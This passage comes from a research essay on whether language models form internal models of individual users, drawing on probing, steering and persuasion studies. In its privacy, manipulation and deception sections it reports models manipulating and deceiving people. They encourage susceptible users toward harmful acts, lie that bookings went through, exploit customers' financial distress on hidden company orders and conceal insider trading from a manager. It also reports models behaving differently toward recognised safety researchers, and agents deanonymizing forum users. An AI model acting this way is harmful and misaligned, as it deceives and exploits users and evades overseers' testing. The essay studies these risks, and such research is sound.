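In another task, the models saw up to 50 film ratings from one user, with the titles hidden, and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to and how that user would rate another film. Here are the average distances from the ideal probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 the worst possible:

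| Model | Error about the user's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger model was better at identifying the type of user but worse at predicting the rating. The set-up may partly explain this, because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the ideal calculation used the full spread. A model that confidently predicted the average would therefore look far from ideal. Even success at this task would not show that a model can revise its beliefs about one individual, because a type that many users share is a group profile.

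A medical task comes closer to the noise test. Simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them or played them down. An assistant that has detected a habit of exaggeration should give less weight to "the worst pain ever". By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true style, but errors in judging urgency stayed roughly flat. Writing the inferred style into the prompt helped several models, which suggests that they had not been fully using it.

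Samanta and colleagues also tested whether talking with someone changes how a model weighs the evidence. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model either read the facts one at a time or received the same facts in a conversation with a simulated poster, replying after each message. The conversation made models less likely to blame the poster. This bias was strongest early on. Larger models reduced it as more evidence arrived, while smaller ones tended to keep it. The bias made estimates worse when the poster was at fault and better when the poster was not, so the average error across both kinds of case changed little for most models.

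If Ana describes a quarrel with Carla, the assistant might therefore judge Ana more kindly than it would if it read the same facts as an outsider. The model's own replies may add to this bias. Llama 3B, for example, told one apologetic poster who was at fault that they had done nothing wrong, and that reassurance then became part of the context for its next judgment. A model should not treat its own reassurance as evidence about the user. But the experiment measured the probabilities that the models gave in answer to multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether the bias is in an internal belief or only in the answer.

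### When a stereotype outweighs what the user said

A direct statement should usually move an estimate much further than a hint. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this in *Reading Between the Prompts* with 14,000 artificial conversations, using probes to track how three models represented the user. In some conversations, users first stated their age, gender, race or class, then spent six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a different group. In one example, a man asks about clothing design.

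When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what users had said about themselves, although probe accuracy for age in OLMo 2 7B fell to 67%. Stereotypes that clashed with what users had said had a larger effect, especially in Gemma 2 9B. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama 3.1 8B was more resistant, but the probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 39% of the time.

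If a user writes "I'm a man" and mentions six hobbies more common among women, a network that concludes the user is a woman is probably wrong. Suppose the odds start even, and men are 1,000 times as likely as women to write "I'm a man". If the hobbies were independent evidence, each twice as likely to come from a woman, together they would divide the odds by 2⁶ = 64. The odds would still be about 16 to 1, or 94%, that the user is a man. The true figure should be higher, because someone with one of these hobbies is more likely to have the others. The network has either given the statement too little weight or counted overlapping evidence more than once.

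The probe might be responding partly to the topic rather than to a belief about the user, but gender stereotypes also affected Gemma's answers. When users asked for advice or a story in which their gender mattered, stereotypes made mentions of the wrong gender 8 to 26 percentage points more common. The models rarely named the stereotyped group when users asked directly about their own demographics, so asking an assistant what it believes about its user would miss much of the problem.

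Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the models towards the group that the user had stated. By the end, the models ranked that group as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When users had not said who they were, steering towards "no information" worked less well, and answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

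The mistaken state could be a bad model of the man who likes clothing design, or a model of the group "women". On the functional view, it is a bad model of him, since the assistant uses it to answer him. If specificity is necessary, it is not an individual model, because anyone who made the same statement and raised the same topics would produce the same reading. It seems best to call it a group profile that the assistant has applied to the wrong person.

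Correcting the gender would only make the group profile accurate, and steering doesn't show that the state responds to evidence, because the researchers had to supply the right answer. A better test is whether evidence from one person can move the state away from what is typical of their group. Suppose the assistant assumes that nurses want reassurance, but Ana, a nurse, keeps asking for blunt criticism. If its estimate of what she wants gradually changes while its estimate for Bea, another nurse, does not, the state was a model of Ana that started out poor and improved with her evidence. If nothing Ana says can change the estimate, the state reflects only what the assistant assumes about nurses.

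### Tracking revision with real people

None of these experiments tracks how the internal state of a frontier model without special training changes as it talks with real people. Qiu and colleagues used real people but measured only the models' recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined activations, but they used small models and simulated users, and found the beliefs only after special training. The other studies also used simulated or templated users, and most of the models they tested are now old. Current frontier models may revise their estimates much better without special training.

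To find out, researchers could recruit many pairs of people with the same group profile, like Ana and Bea, and have each person plan several trips with an assistant. They would estimate the likelihoods for the ideal calculation from how often other participants with a given priority pick the cheapest flight. After each choice, they would copy the conversation, ask the same neutral question in the copy and record the activations, so that the question didn't affect the original conversation. They would need to train new probes for each stage, using data from other people, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same probe can give reversed readings later in a conversation.

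The researchers could then run all four tests from the first table. They would replay Ana's choices in a different order, say that a colleague had made one of them, and check whether her choices changed the estimate of how she feels about stopovers. To test for confusion between people, they would have Ana mention Bea's travel plans, then check that Ana's later choices barely changed the estimate of Bea. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so the companies that own those models would have to run the experiment or give others access.

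Real people would make the ideal calculation harder. In Qiu's experiment, participants' choices did not always match their stated preferences. Preferences also change, as when Ana gets a better-paid job and stops looking for the cheapest flight. Her latest choices should then count for more than her earlier ones, so a good model of her would no longer pass the order test.

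## Does the state drive predictions about the person, actions toward them, or both?

Even an accurate, up-to-date estimate of what Ana wants doesn't help her if it never affects what the assistant does. The assistant could use the estimate to predict what she will say or choose, or to decide what to say to her or how to act toward her. Either use meets the causal-use criterion, but a test of one may show nothing about the other.

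Suppose the assistant advises Ana to sign a two-year lease in Leeds. When a researcher has it write her next message, it produces "I told you, I'm moving abroad in spring." The assistant can predict her objection, but this ability didn't improve its advice. Conversely, training may have linked a state for "wants bluntness" directly to shorter, harsher replies. These would suit Ana, but the state might play no part in predicting how she would react to a gentler reply.

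Chat software marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, so researchers can test the state's effects on forecasts and actions separately. Text the network produces in the assistant's turn is an action toward Ana, and text it produces in her turn is a forecast of what she will write. An answer to a question about her, such as "What is this user's income?", is a third kind of output, a judgment, which might support a forecast or an action or affect neither. Most intervention studies have measured judgments and actions, and few have measured forecasts.

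### Changing what the user is told

In 2024 Viégas, Wattenberg and their colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them and let them change it. They trained probes on invented conversations to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and steered the chatbot on the same four attributes. The false answer about flights to Hawaii came from this work. It left open how much such a state matters when nobody steers the chatbot.

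It is harder to establish that the internal state drives the reply, because a cue can also affect the reply without going through that state. A user who mentions a yacht may get expensive hotel recommendations because the chatbot has inferred that they are rich, or because yachts and expensive hotels often appear together in text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used causal mediation analysis to separate these two routes in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by the same team. They measured how much a user's attributes changed the internal state, then how much those changes affected the reply. The state played a causal role in every model they tested. This is better evidence than steering alone, but it concerns actions and group attributes, not predictions about one person.

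### What answers presuppose

A model's answers can reveal an assumption about the user that the model never states. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate, a model that answers in euros has probably assumed that the user is French. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) calls such an assumption a revealed belief.

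The researchers wrote system prompts covering 80 attributes and paired them with questions whose answers should depend on those attributes. In one pair, the system prompt said that the user exercised a few times a month, and the user asked how many calories to eat per day. Another model classified each answer by the value of the attribute it reflected, if any. The researchers kept a pair only if the answer reflected the right value, and did so more strongly than it would have without the system prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs passed. In the other four-fifths, the information was in the context but did not clearly show in the answer, perhaps often because the question didn't require it.

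The researchers then trained a second copy of the model, the decoder, to answer plain-English questions about the first copy's activations, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. They used only the activations from the user's message, so that the decoder could not simply read the system prompt. The decoder had to pass two tests:

- Consistency: its answer matches the model's revealed belief.
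- Control: if researchers edit the activations until the decoder's answer changes, the model's behaviour changes to match.

They also tested the decoder on real conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose participants reported their own demographics. It identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The researchers also had the model write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, to reveal which gender it assumed. The decoder matched this revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at reading the model's assumption than at identifying the user's actual gender. Other requests could bias the result. For example, the model's stories about the user almost always had a female main character. The researchers found no suitable requests for other attributes or for the larger Llama model, so the evidence about revealed beliefs in real conversations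 covers only gender in one small model.

A decoder that read one middle layer was about as accurate as one that read every layer, but it was much worse for controlling the model's behaviour. When the researchers adjusted the activations to change the one-layer decoder's answer, the behaviour changed far less than the answer did. With the all-layer decoder, the behaviour usually changed too. One possible reason is that editing a middle layer leaves the earlier layers' keys and values unchanged, so later tokens can still read the old attribute from them. But a decoder that read the keys and values at every layer also failed to control the behaviour, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation.

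Another possibility is that the edits, which were designed to change the decoder's answer, changed little else. The researchers also amplified neurons that they had traced to the model's beliefs about particular countries, such as France. The one-layer decoder tracked the resulting changes in behaviour as well as the all-layer decoder did, so it could detect a real change in the model's belief.

### Writing a belief into the network

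Holmov and colleagues designed their method, Belief Self-Distillation, for both reading and writing. One matrix, *A*, compresses the activation *h* of the copy that has read the conversation into a vector *v* of 128 numbers. Another matrix, *B*, adds this vector to the activation *s* of the copy that has not:

*v* = *Ah*

new *s* = *s* + *Bv*

Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. The researchers used about 50,000 conversations and needed no labels for who the users really were.

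Steering through *v* flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the user, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. Part of this advantage probably comes from training the vector to reproduce the same kind of multiple-choice answers that the test measured. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 13 in Qwen3, where a random push alone flipped 27% of answers. The flips also spread to attributes the researchers had not targeted, so it is hard to know which belief caused a given change in behaviour.

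These flipped answers are judgments about the user. In some examples, a different user vector changed a film recommendation, which is an action toward the user. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing a model's estimate of the user's intentions changes how often it refuses harmful requests. They did not measure whether the vector affects forecasts of what the user will write next.

The vectors for different users were very similar, with an average cosine similarity to the mean vector of about 0.9. That leaves about a fifth of each vector's squared length (1 − 0.9²) to distinguish one user from another. The mean vector represents a default user, a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Much of the assistant's state about Ana may therefore be the same for everyone. The remaining fifth includes differences between groups, so the part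 specific to her would be even smaller.

Researchers may also edit the wrong state if they find it using artificial statements such as "I'm a woman." On natural conversations, probes trained on such statements scored 0.4, while probes trained on the models' own judgments scored about 0.7. The direction that represents a stated gender may therefore differ from the one that represents a guess from context, and editing the first might leave the second unchanged.

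### From cues to recommendations

If an internal state drives an action, the size of a change in the state should help predict the size of the change in the action. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with pairs of conversations in five models. In one conversation of each pair, every user message contained a cue, such as slang or a hobby, associated with a race, gender or age group. The other used neutral filler. Both ended with a request for five films.

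For each pair, the researchers calculated

Δ = activation after the cues − activation after the filler

at the last token of the request. They used layers where patching had shown that the cues affected the output. Where cues clearly changed the recommendations, a larger Δ usually meant a larger change in the films. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues associated with Asian users in Llama-3-8B. Cues associated with white users did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlations were weak.

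When a conversation contained cues of two kinds, such as race and gender, their effects on the network's internal state largely added up, but the change in the films was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes each cue produced alone. A network may therefore contain more information about Ana than its replies show.

The researchers then removed a cue's average direction, *v*, from the activations:

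new *h* = *h* − *α*(*v* · *h*)*v*

Setting *α* to 1 removes the component along *v*. The largest effects came at *α* = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. At that strength, the share of films associated with the cued race fell by 12.8 percentage points in Qwen3-8B's conversations about race and age, while the same edit along a random direction had almost no effect. The edits were not always selective. Removing gender in Mistral reduced the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and barely changed the share of race-associated ones, but removing race in Qwen reduced age-associated films almost as much as race-associated ones.

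Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer who the user is. A model may suggest children's films to someone who asks about playground games because of the topic, even if it represents nothing about the person's age. The internal differences were also highly specific to each conversation. The researchers could largely reconstruct the effect of two combined cues from their separate effects in the same conversation, but not from those in another. This specificity might come from the wording of the conversation, so it does not show that the state was specific to a person.

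### Good forecasts and poor moves

Games make it easier to compare forecasts with actions, because a forecast of the opponent implies a best move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games where both players choose A or B. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds. If *b* is the forecast and *u* the model's payoff, the value of move *a* is

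*b*(A) × *u*(*a*, A) + *b*(B) × *u*(*a*, B)

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the opponent playing A and 30% to B. The model would score 2 points against A and 6 against B by playing A, or 5 and 3 by playing B. Playing A therefore averages 3.2 points and playing B averages 4.4, so the model should play B.

Probes recovered the opponent's strategy from the models' activations more accurately than the models reported it when asked. Internal beliefs were also more accurate than stated ones in three of the four other comparisons, which included the opponent's card in a poker game and the identity of a hidden player. But the models often failed to act on this information. In about 95% of the two-choice games, a model would have earned more by playing the best move against the forecast decoded from its activations. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play,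 and playing the best move against its decoded forecast could have achieved 96% of the rest.

The researchers also steered the models towards believing that the opponent had a different strategy. This moved the models' choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded forecast into the prompt affected the choices more strongly but did not reliably raise payoffs. Part of the problem was that the models favoured whichever move was labelled "A", a bias unrelated to the opponent.

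The result doesn't prove that the models formed a forecast and then ignored it. A simple count of past moves comes close to giving the opponent's strategy, and a linear predictor that saw only those moves did almost as well as the probe. The information may have been easy to extract from the models' activations even though the models never used it to form a forecast. Similarly, a probe that can predict whether Ana will reject a lease does not show that the assistant has made that prediction.

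The gap is smaller in some newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two choices but returned in games with three. Training can also help. The Gemma model trained on an ideal program's guesses used its beliefs about as well as it could.

### Writing the user's next message

The most direct way to test whether a model can predict real users is to have it write their next message. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026), 11 open models answered a question and then wrote the user's next message. Another model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation.

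The Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, solved between 42% and 97% of a set of school maths problems. When they always chose the most likely next token, at most 1% of the user turns they wrote on these problems were genuine follow-ups. Their most common failure across all the tests was repeating the user's original question, while the gpt-oss models usually repeated the assistant's answer.

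But these models could sometimes write a follow-up. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled its words more randomly, its follow-up rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 22%. Cutting off the end of GLM-4.7's answers raised its rate from 1% to 55%, and it wrote user turns such as "Complete your answer." The low rates may partly reflect a lack of training on what users write after an answer. A user who has just received the right answer to a maths problem may also have nothing more to say.

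Training a model to act better toward users can also improve its forecasts. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to collaborate over several turns, using only the assistant's turns as the target. Its rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on one benchmark and from 2% to 46% on another, but its maths accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. Reinforcement learning raised the rates only to about 10% but did not reduce accuracy. This is some evidence that acting and forecasting rely on shared abilities, but it does not show that both use the same state about a particular person.

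A forecast only has to be plausible to count as a genuine follow-up. "What would that mean for my pension?" could come from Ana, Bea or almost anyone else, and the test does not compare the forecast with what the real user wrote. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates specific users and argues that existing simulators mostly imitate people's language style while missing their beliefs and emotions. Its simulator is trained to describe the user's state in words as well as write a response, and reinforcement learning aligns these descriptions with what the person wrote. A good test of forecasting should likewise distinguish what Ana would say from how she would say it.

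### Changing one fact about Ana

None of these studies changes one fact about one person and then measures both the model's predictions about that person and its actions toward them. To do this, researchers could start with a conversation in which Ana says that she and Bea, both 34-year-old nurses in Leeds, are applying for jobs abroad. They would write a second version in which only Ana's plan changes and she is staying. They would then patch activations from Ana's plan in the second version into the first.

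Bea has to be in the same conversation as Ana, because an edit to Ana's conversation could not affect a separate one. Bea also has to start with the same plan as Ana, so that any unwanted change to Bea's plan is easy to see.

The researchers would make three copies of the edited conversation:

- To measure the forecast, they add a fixed assistant message offering Ana a two-year lease, then compare the probabilities of two replies in her turn: "I'll be abroad by then" and "Two years suits me."
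- To measure the action, they have Ana ask which lease to take, then compare the probabilities of recommending a short lease and a long one.
- To measure the treatment of Bea, they have Ana ask which lease Bea should take and make the same comparison.

The assistant's message must stay the same throughout the forecasting test, because different advice could change the forecast. Both candidate replies should also be in Ana's usual style, so that the test measures her plans and not her way of writing.

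Each test gives a score:

score = log₂(probability of the "leaving" option / probability of the "staying" option)

Suppose "I'll be abroad by then" is eight times as likely as the alternative before the edit and half as likely as the alternative afterwards. The score falls from 3 to −1, so the edit has shifted the forecast by 4 bits towards staying.

The tests may not be equally sensitive, so the researchers should also measure how much each score shifts when they change Ana's plan in the text itself. If changing the text shifts the forecast by 5 bits, the edit to the state has reproduced 80% of that effect. If changing the text doesn't affect the lease advice, the advice test can't show whether the state drives actions.

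| Forecast of Ana | Reply to Ana | Advice about Bea | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Stays the same | Information about Ana's plan drives both uses. |
| Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | The edited state drives forecasts but not this advice. |
| Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same | The edited state drives this advice but not forecasts. |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The edit affected both women or the topic in general. |
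| Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | The edit missed the state, or the network used another copy. |

The researchers should repeat the experiment with many pairs of people, and compare the edit with random changes of the same size and with changes to an unrelated fact about Ana, such as her allergy. They should start by editing a few tokens and layers, and add more only if the edit has no effect. If they replaced every activation from Ana's message onwards, they would in effect swap one conversation for the other and learn little about where the state is.

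Even if both the forecast and the reply change, the reply may not depend on the forecast, because the network could use the same information about Ana's plans separately for each. To test this, researchers could identify components that matter for predicting her next message but do not represent her plan, then suppress them while the assistant writes its reply. If the advice suits her as well as before, it probably does not depend on the forecast.

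The forecasting test shows only that the edit changes what the network predicts Ana will write. To check whether the original state makes the prediction more accurate, the researchers would need her real next message. They could remove the information that distinguishes her from Bea and measure how the probability the network assigns to that message changes. If the state helps the network predict Ana in particular, the probability should fall, and substituting Bea's information should not restore it.

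## Which criteria matter for privacy, manipulation and deception

Ana may not care whether an assistant's internal state counts as a model of her, but she has good reason to care whether someone could use it to identify her, manipulate her or lie to her. These harms depend on different criteria:

| Harm | Specificity | Persistence | Updating | Causal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an anonymous writer | Essential | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed in the model that read the text |
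| Manipulation | A group profile can be enough | Not needed | May help | Essential |
| A single lie | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not always needed |
| A lie kept up over time | Some | Essential | Essential | Essential |

### Privacy

Suppose Ana complains about her ward on a forum under the name "nightowl". Identifying her requires information that fits Ana and hardly anyone else. A system could form a state containing that information, output her name and discard the state. Persistence would add little, because the posts can be read again. The state also doesn't have to affect any reply, since an outsider who could read it would learn just as much. On the functional view, the trace of Ana's unusual punctuation was not part of any model of her, but it could still identify her.

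Earlier work mostly inferred attributes. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from Reddit posts. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a forum post, gave GPT-3.5 an average of 300 words from each person's dating profile. The model was right about gender 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and college education 79%, compared with baselines of 50%, 60% and 56%. On sexual orientation it did worse than the baseline. Inferences like these can harm someone who writes under their own name, even if they amount only to a group profile, but they don't reveal who wrote an anonymous post.

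Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the next step, from attributes to a name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. AI agents with web access correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names the agents gave were right. A larger test involved finding the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 accounts. Picking one account out of that many takes 16.4 bits of information, compared with the 33 needed to single out one person among everyone alive. The best method found 45% of the users when set so that 99% of its matches were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

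A third test shows why this harm requires neither persistence nor updating. Lermen and colleagues split the Reddit histories of 5,000 users into two parts separated by a year, then mixed the later parts with those of 5,000 other people. Language models matched about a third of the users to their later posts, and again 99% of the matches were correct. The models stored nothing about anyone during that year. The information remained in the posts, and some of it was still useful a year later. Several models also divided the work, so no single network had to hold a model of the person throughout.

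People who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Identifying someone also requires a second record to match. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an agent listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The right author was on the list 1.2% of the time when the agent relied on web searches and the model's own knowledge, and 78% of the time when it had a database of authors' earlier articles. If nothing about Ana is public under her own name, a state could be specific to her without leading anyone to that name, though it might connect nightowl to another of her accounts.

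### Manipulation

Information about Ana can't help an assistant manipulate her unless it affects what the assistant tells her, so manipulation that exploits such information requires causal use. It is less clear how much specificity this kind of manipulation requires.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher than with the same human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance.

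The experiment does not establish that the group profile of six facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, and the paper's original result for it contained a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the odds were 49% higher with the facts, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (*P* = 0.07).

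*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that personalization had a small but clear persuasive benefit. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Without personalization, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic prompt.

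Some of these models received more than a group profile, because their prompts included the person's initial opinion and their stated reasons for it. Even this individual information made little difference. One reason may be that the other models could also get information about the person from the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

The two studies conflict less than they first seemed to, because the corrected result is compatible with either a small or a large benefit. Earlier results were also mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's tailored political messages worked no better than its generic ones, even when it used more attributes. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that ChatGPT's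 messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the right demographic group raised more money than generic appeals in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both.

Small average effects can hide large effects on a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Only 2% of users would approve if the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the background descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to encourage these users while giving appropriate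 advice to nearly everyone else, which only required it to recognise a type of person rather than a particular individual.

A single sentence can be enough to expose someone to this kind of targeting. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions to promote the voucher, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the company's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Across 540 such decisions, 14 of the models pushed the company's choice, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money worries to do so. The other model, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the company's choice in at most about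 2% of replies.

These conversations were each one message and one reply, so the manipulation required neither persistence nor updating. If Ana mentioned money trouble and Bea did not, that detail would distinguish the two women. But the assistant could use the same pitch on anyone short of money, so it would not need a model that singled Ana out.

Updating might still make manipulation more effective. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In some conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals and 12 of 46 without them. However, the study is very small, and the chatbot's instructions may have contributed to the difference, because the prompt to infer the person's state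 and adapt its tone was included only in the conversations with signals.

Persuasion can also succeed when the persuader has little information about what the listener thinks. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader had to reveal some facts about three policies and withhold others so that a target would choose a particular one. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 65% of the time if it could see what the target knew and valued, but only 6% if it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders succeeded 22% and 29% of the time. When people played the target, o3 succeeded 51% of the time even without seeing what they knew. They may have responded to rhetoric, or volunteered information that the program gave only when asked. (o3 dates from April 2025, and newer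 models may be better at finding out what a target knows.)

### Deception

Suppose an assistant fails to send one of Ana's job applications but tells her that it went out on Monday. Whether she believes this depends on whether she has heard from the employer and whether she can check, and has little to do with her age, job or city.

A single lie may require no information about the listener. In another task that Williams and colleagues designed, models learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. No user could see the failure, so the same lie could work on all of them.

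Keeping up a lie is harder. *Language Models Model Us* compares it to a long confidence trick, in which one unbelievable claim can permanently destroy the victim's trust. To avoid this, the deceiver needs a good model of what the victim believes. The post's experiments measured only demographics, which it treats as a first step towards measuring beliefs. Its argument is therefore more direct support than its results for the claim that the deceiver's model needs updating.

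*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) offers a simple way to formalise the listener's side. The listener assigns probabilities to facts and takes each statement she hears to be true with probability 1 − *ε*. If *ε* is 0.05, Ana is 95% sure that her application went out, which is odds of 19 to 1. Now suppose she gets an email from the employer that is 50 times as likely if nothing arrived. Her odds become

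19 / 50 = 0.38 to 1

or a probability of 28%. If the assistant's state still represented her as 95% sure, the assistant might repeat a lie that she had mostly stopped believing.

A sustained lie to Ana requires some specificity, because it depends on what she has just read, which is not part of her group profile. The state doesn't need to be specific enough to identify her, since the same state would serve for anyone who had received that email. The lie also requires persistence, because the assistant must stay consistent with what it told her earlier.

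*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether models take account of what a listener knows. A model played a trader who had acted on an inside tip and then had to tell a manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In some prompts Amy already knew about the tip, and in others she knew only what the trader reported. When she did not already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in a Gemma model and 13 points higher in a Qwen model. These figures are averages, and the effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 and 1).

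The models' choices therefore depended on what Amy knew, at least for some wordings. But the prompt stated outright what she knew, so the result is evidence of causal use and not of updating. To test updating, researchers could have Amy find out about the tip partway through a conversation and check whether the models' preference for concealment then falls.

### If only behaviour can do harm

Someone might object that these internal criteria don't matter, because a system harms people through what it does, not what it represents. If two assistants give Ana the same bad advice, she is equally badly off whatever their internal states.

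That is right about harm that has already happened, but internal states can help predict what a system will do when conditions change. Suppose two assistants both admit to Ana that her application never went out. The first would admit it regardless, while the second does so only because its state represents her as able to check with the employer. Their replies are the same until she can no longer check. Researchers could find the difference earlier by editing that state and seeing whether the second assistant starts to lie. Similarly, changing a model's estimate of a user's intentions changes how often it refuses harmful requests.

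Enough behavioural tests might also reveal the difference, but testers have to think of the right conditions. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model that targeted 2% of users, it scored no worse than the original model. The tests apparently lacked the cues that triggered its harmful advice. If researchers found an internal state that separated the susceptible users from the rest, they would know which cues to test. Claude's behaviour also shifted towards people it recognised, and some of the largest shifts were for AI safety researchers, so testers may see different behaviour from what Ana sees.

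A conversation may not reveal why an assistant behaved as it did either. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and these still worked well when the company told the assistant to hide its goal. But classifiers meant to detect whether a company's goal had caused a sales pitch scored only 53 to 61 in those cases (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the lower figure to 84. The cause matters because withdrawing the company's instructions should stop a pitch that comes from them, but may not stop one that comes from the model's own tendencies.

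The objection is weakest for privacy. Two assistants could give Ana identical advice for years while only one stored information that could link her to nightowl. She would be harmed when someone else got hold of that information, and nobody could have detected the risk by testing the assistants' replies.
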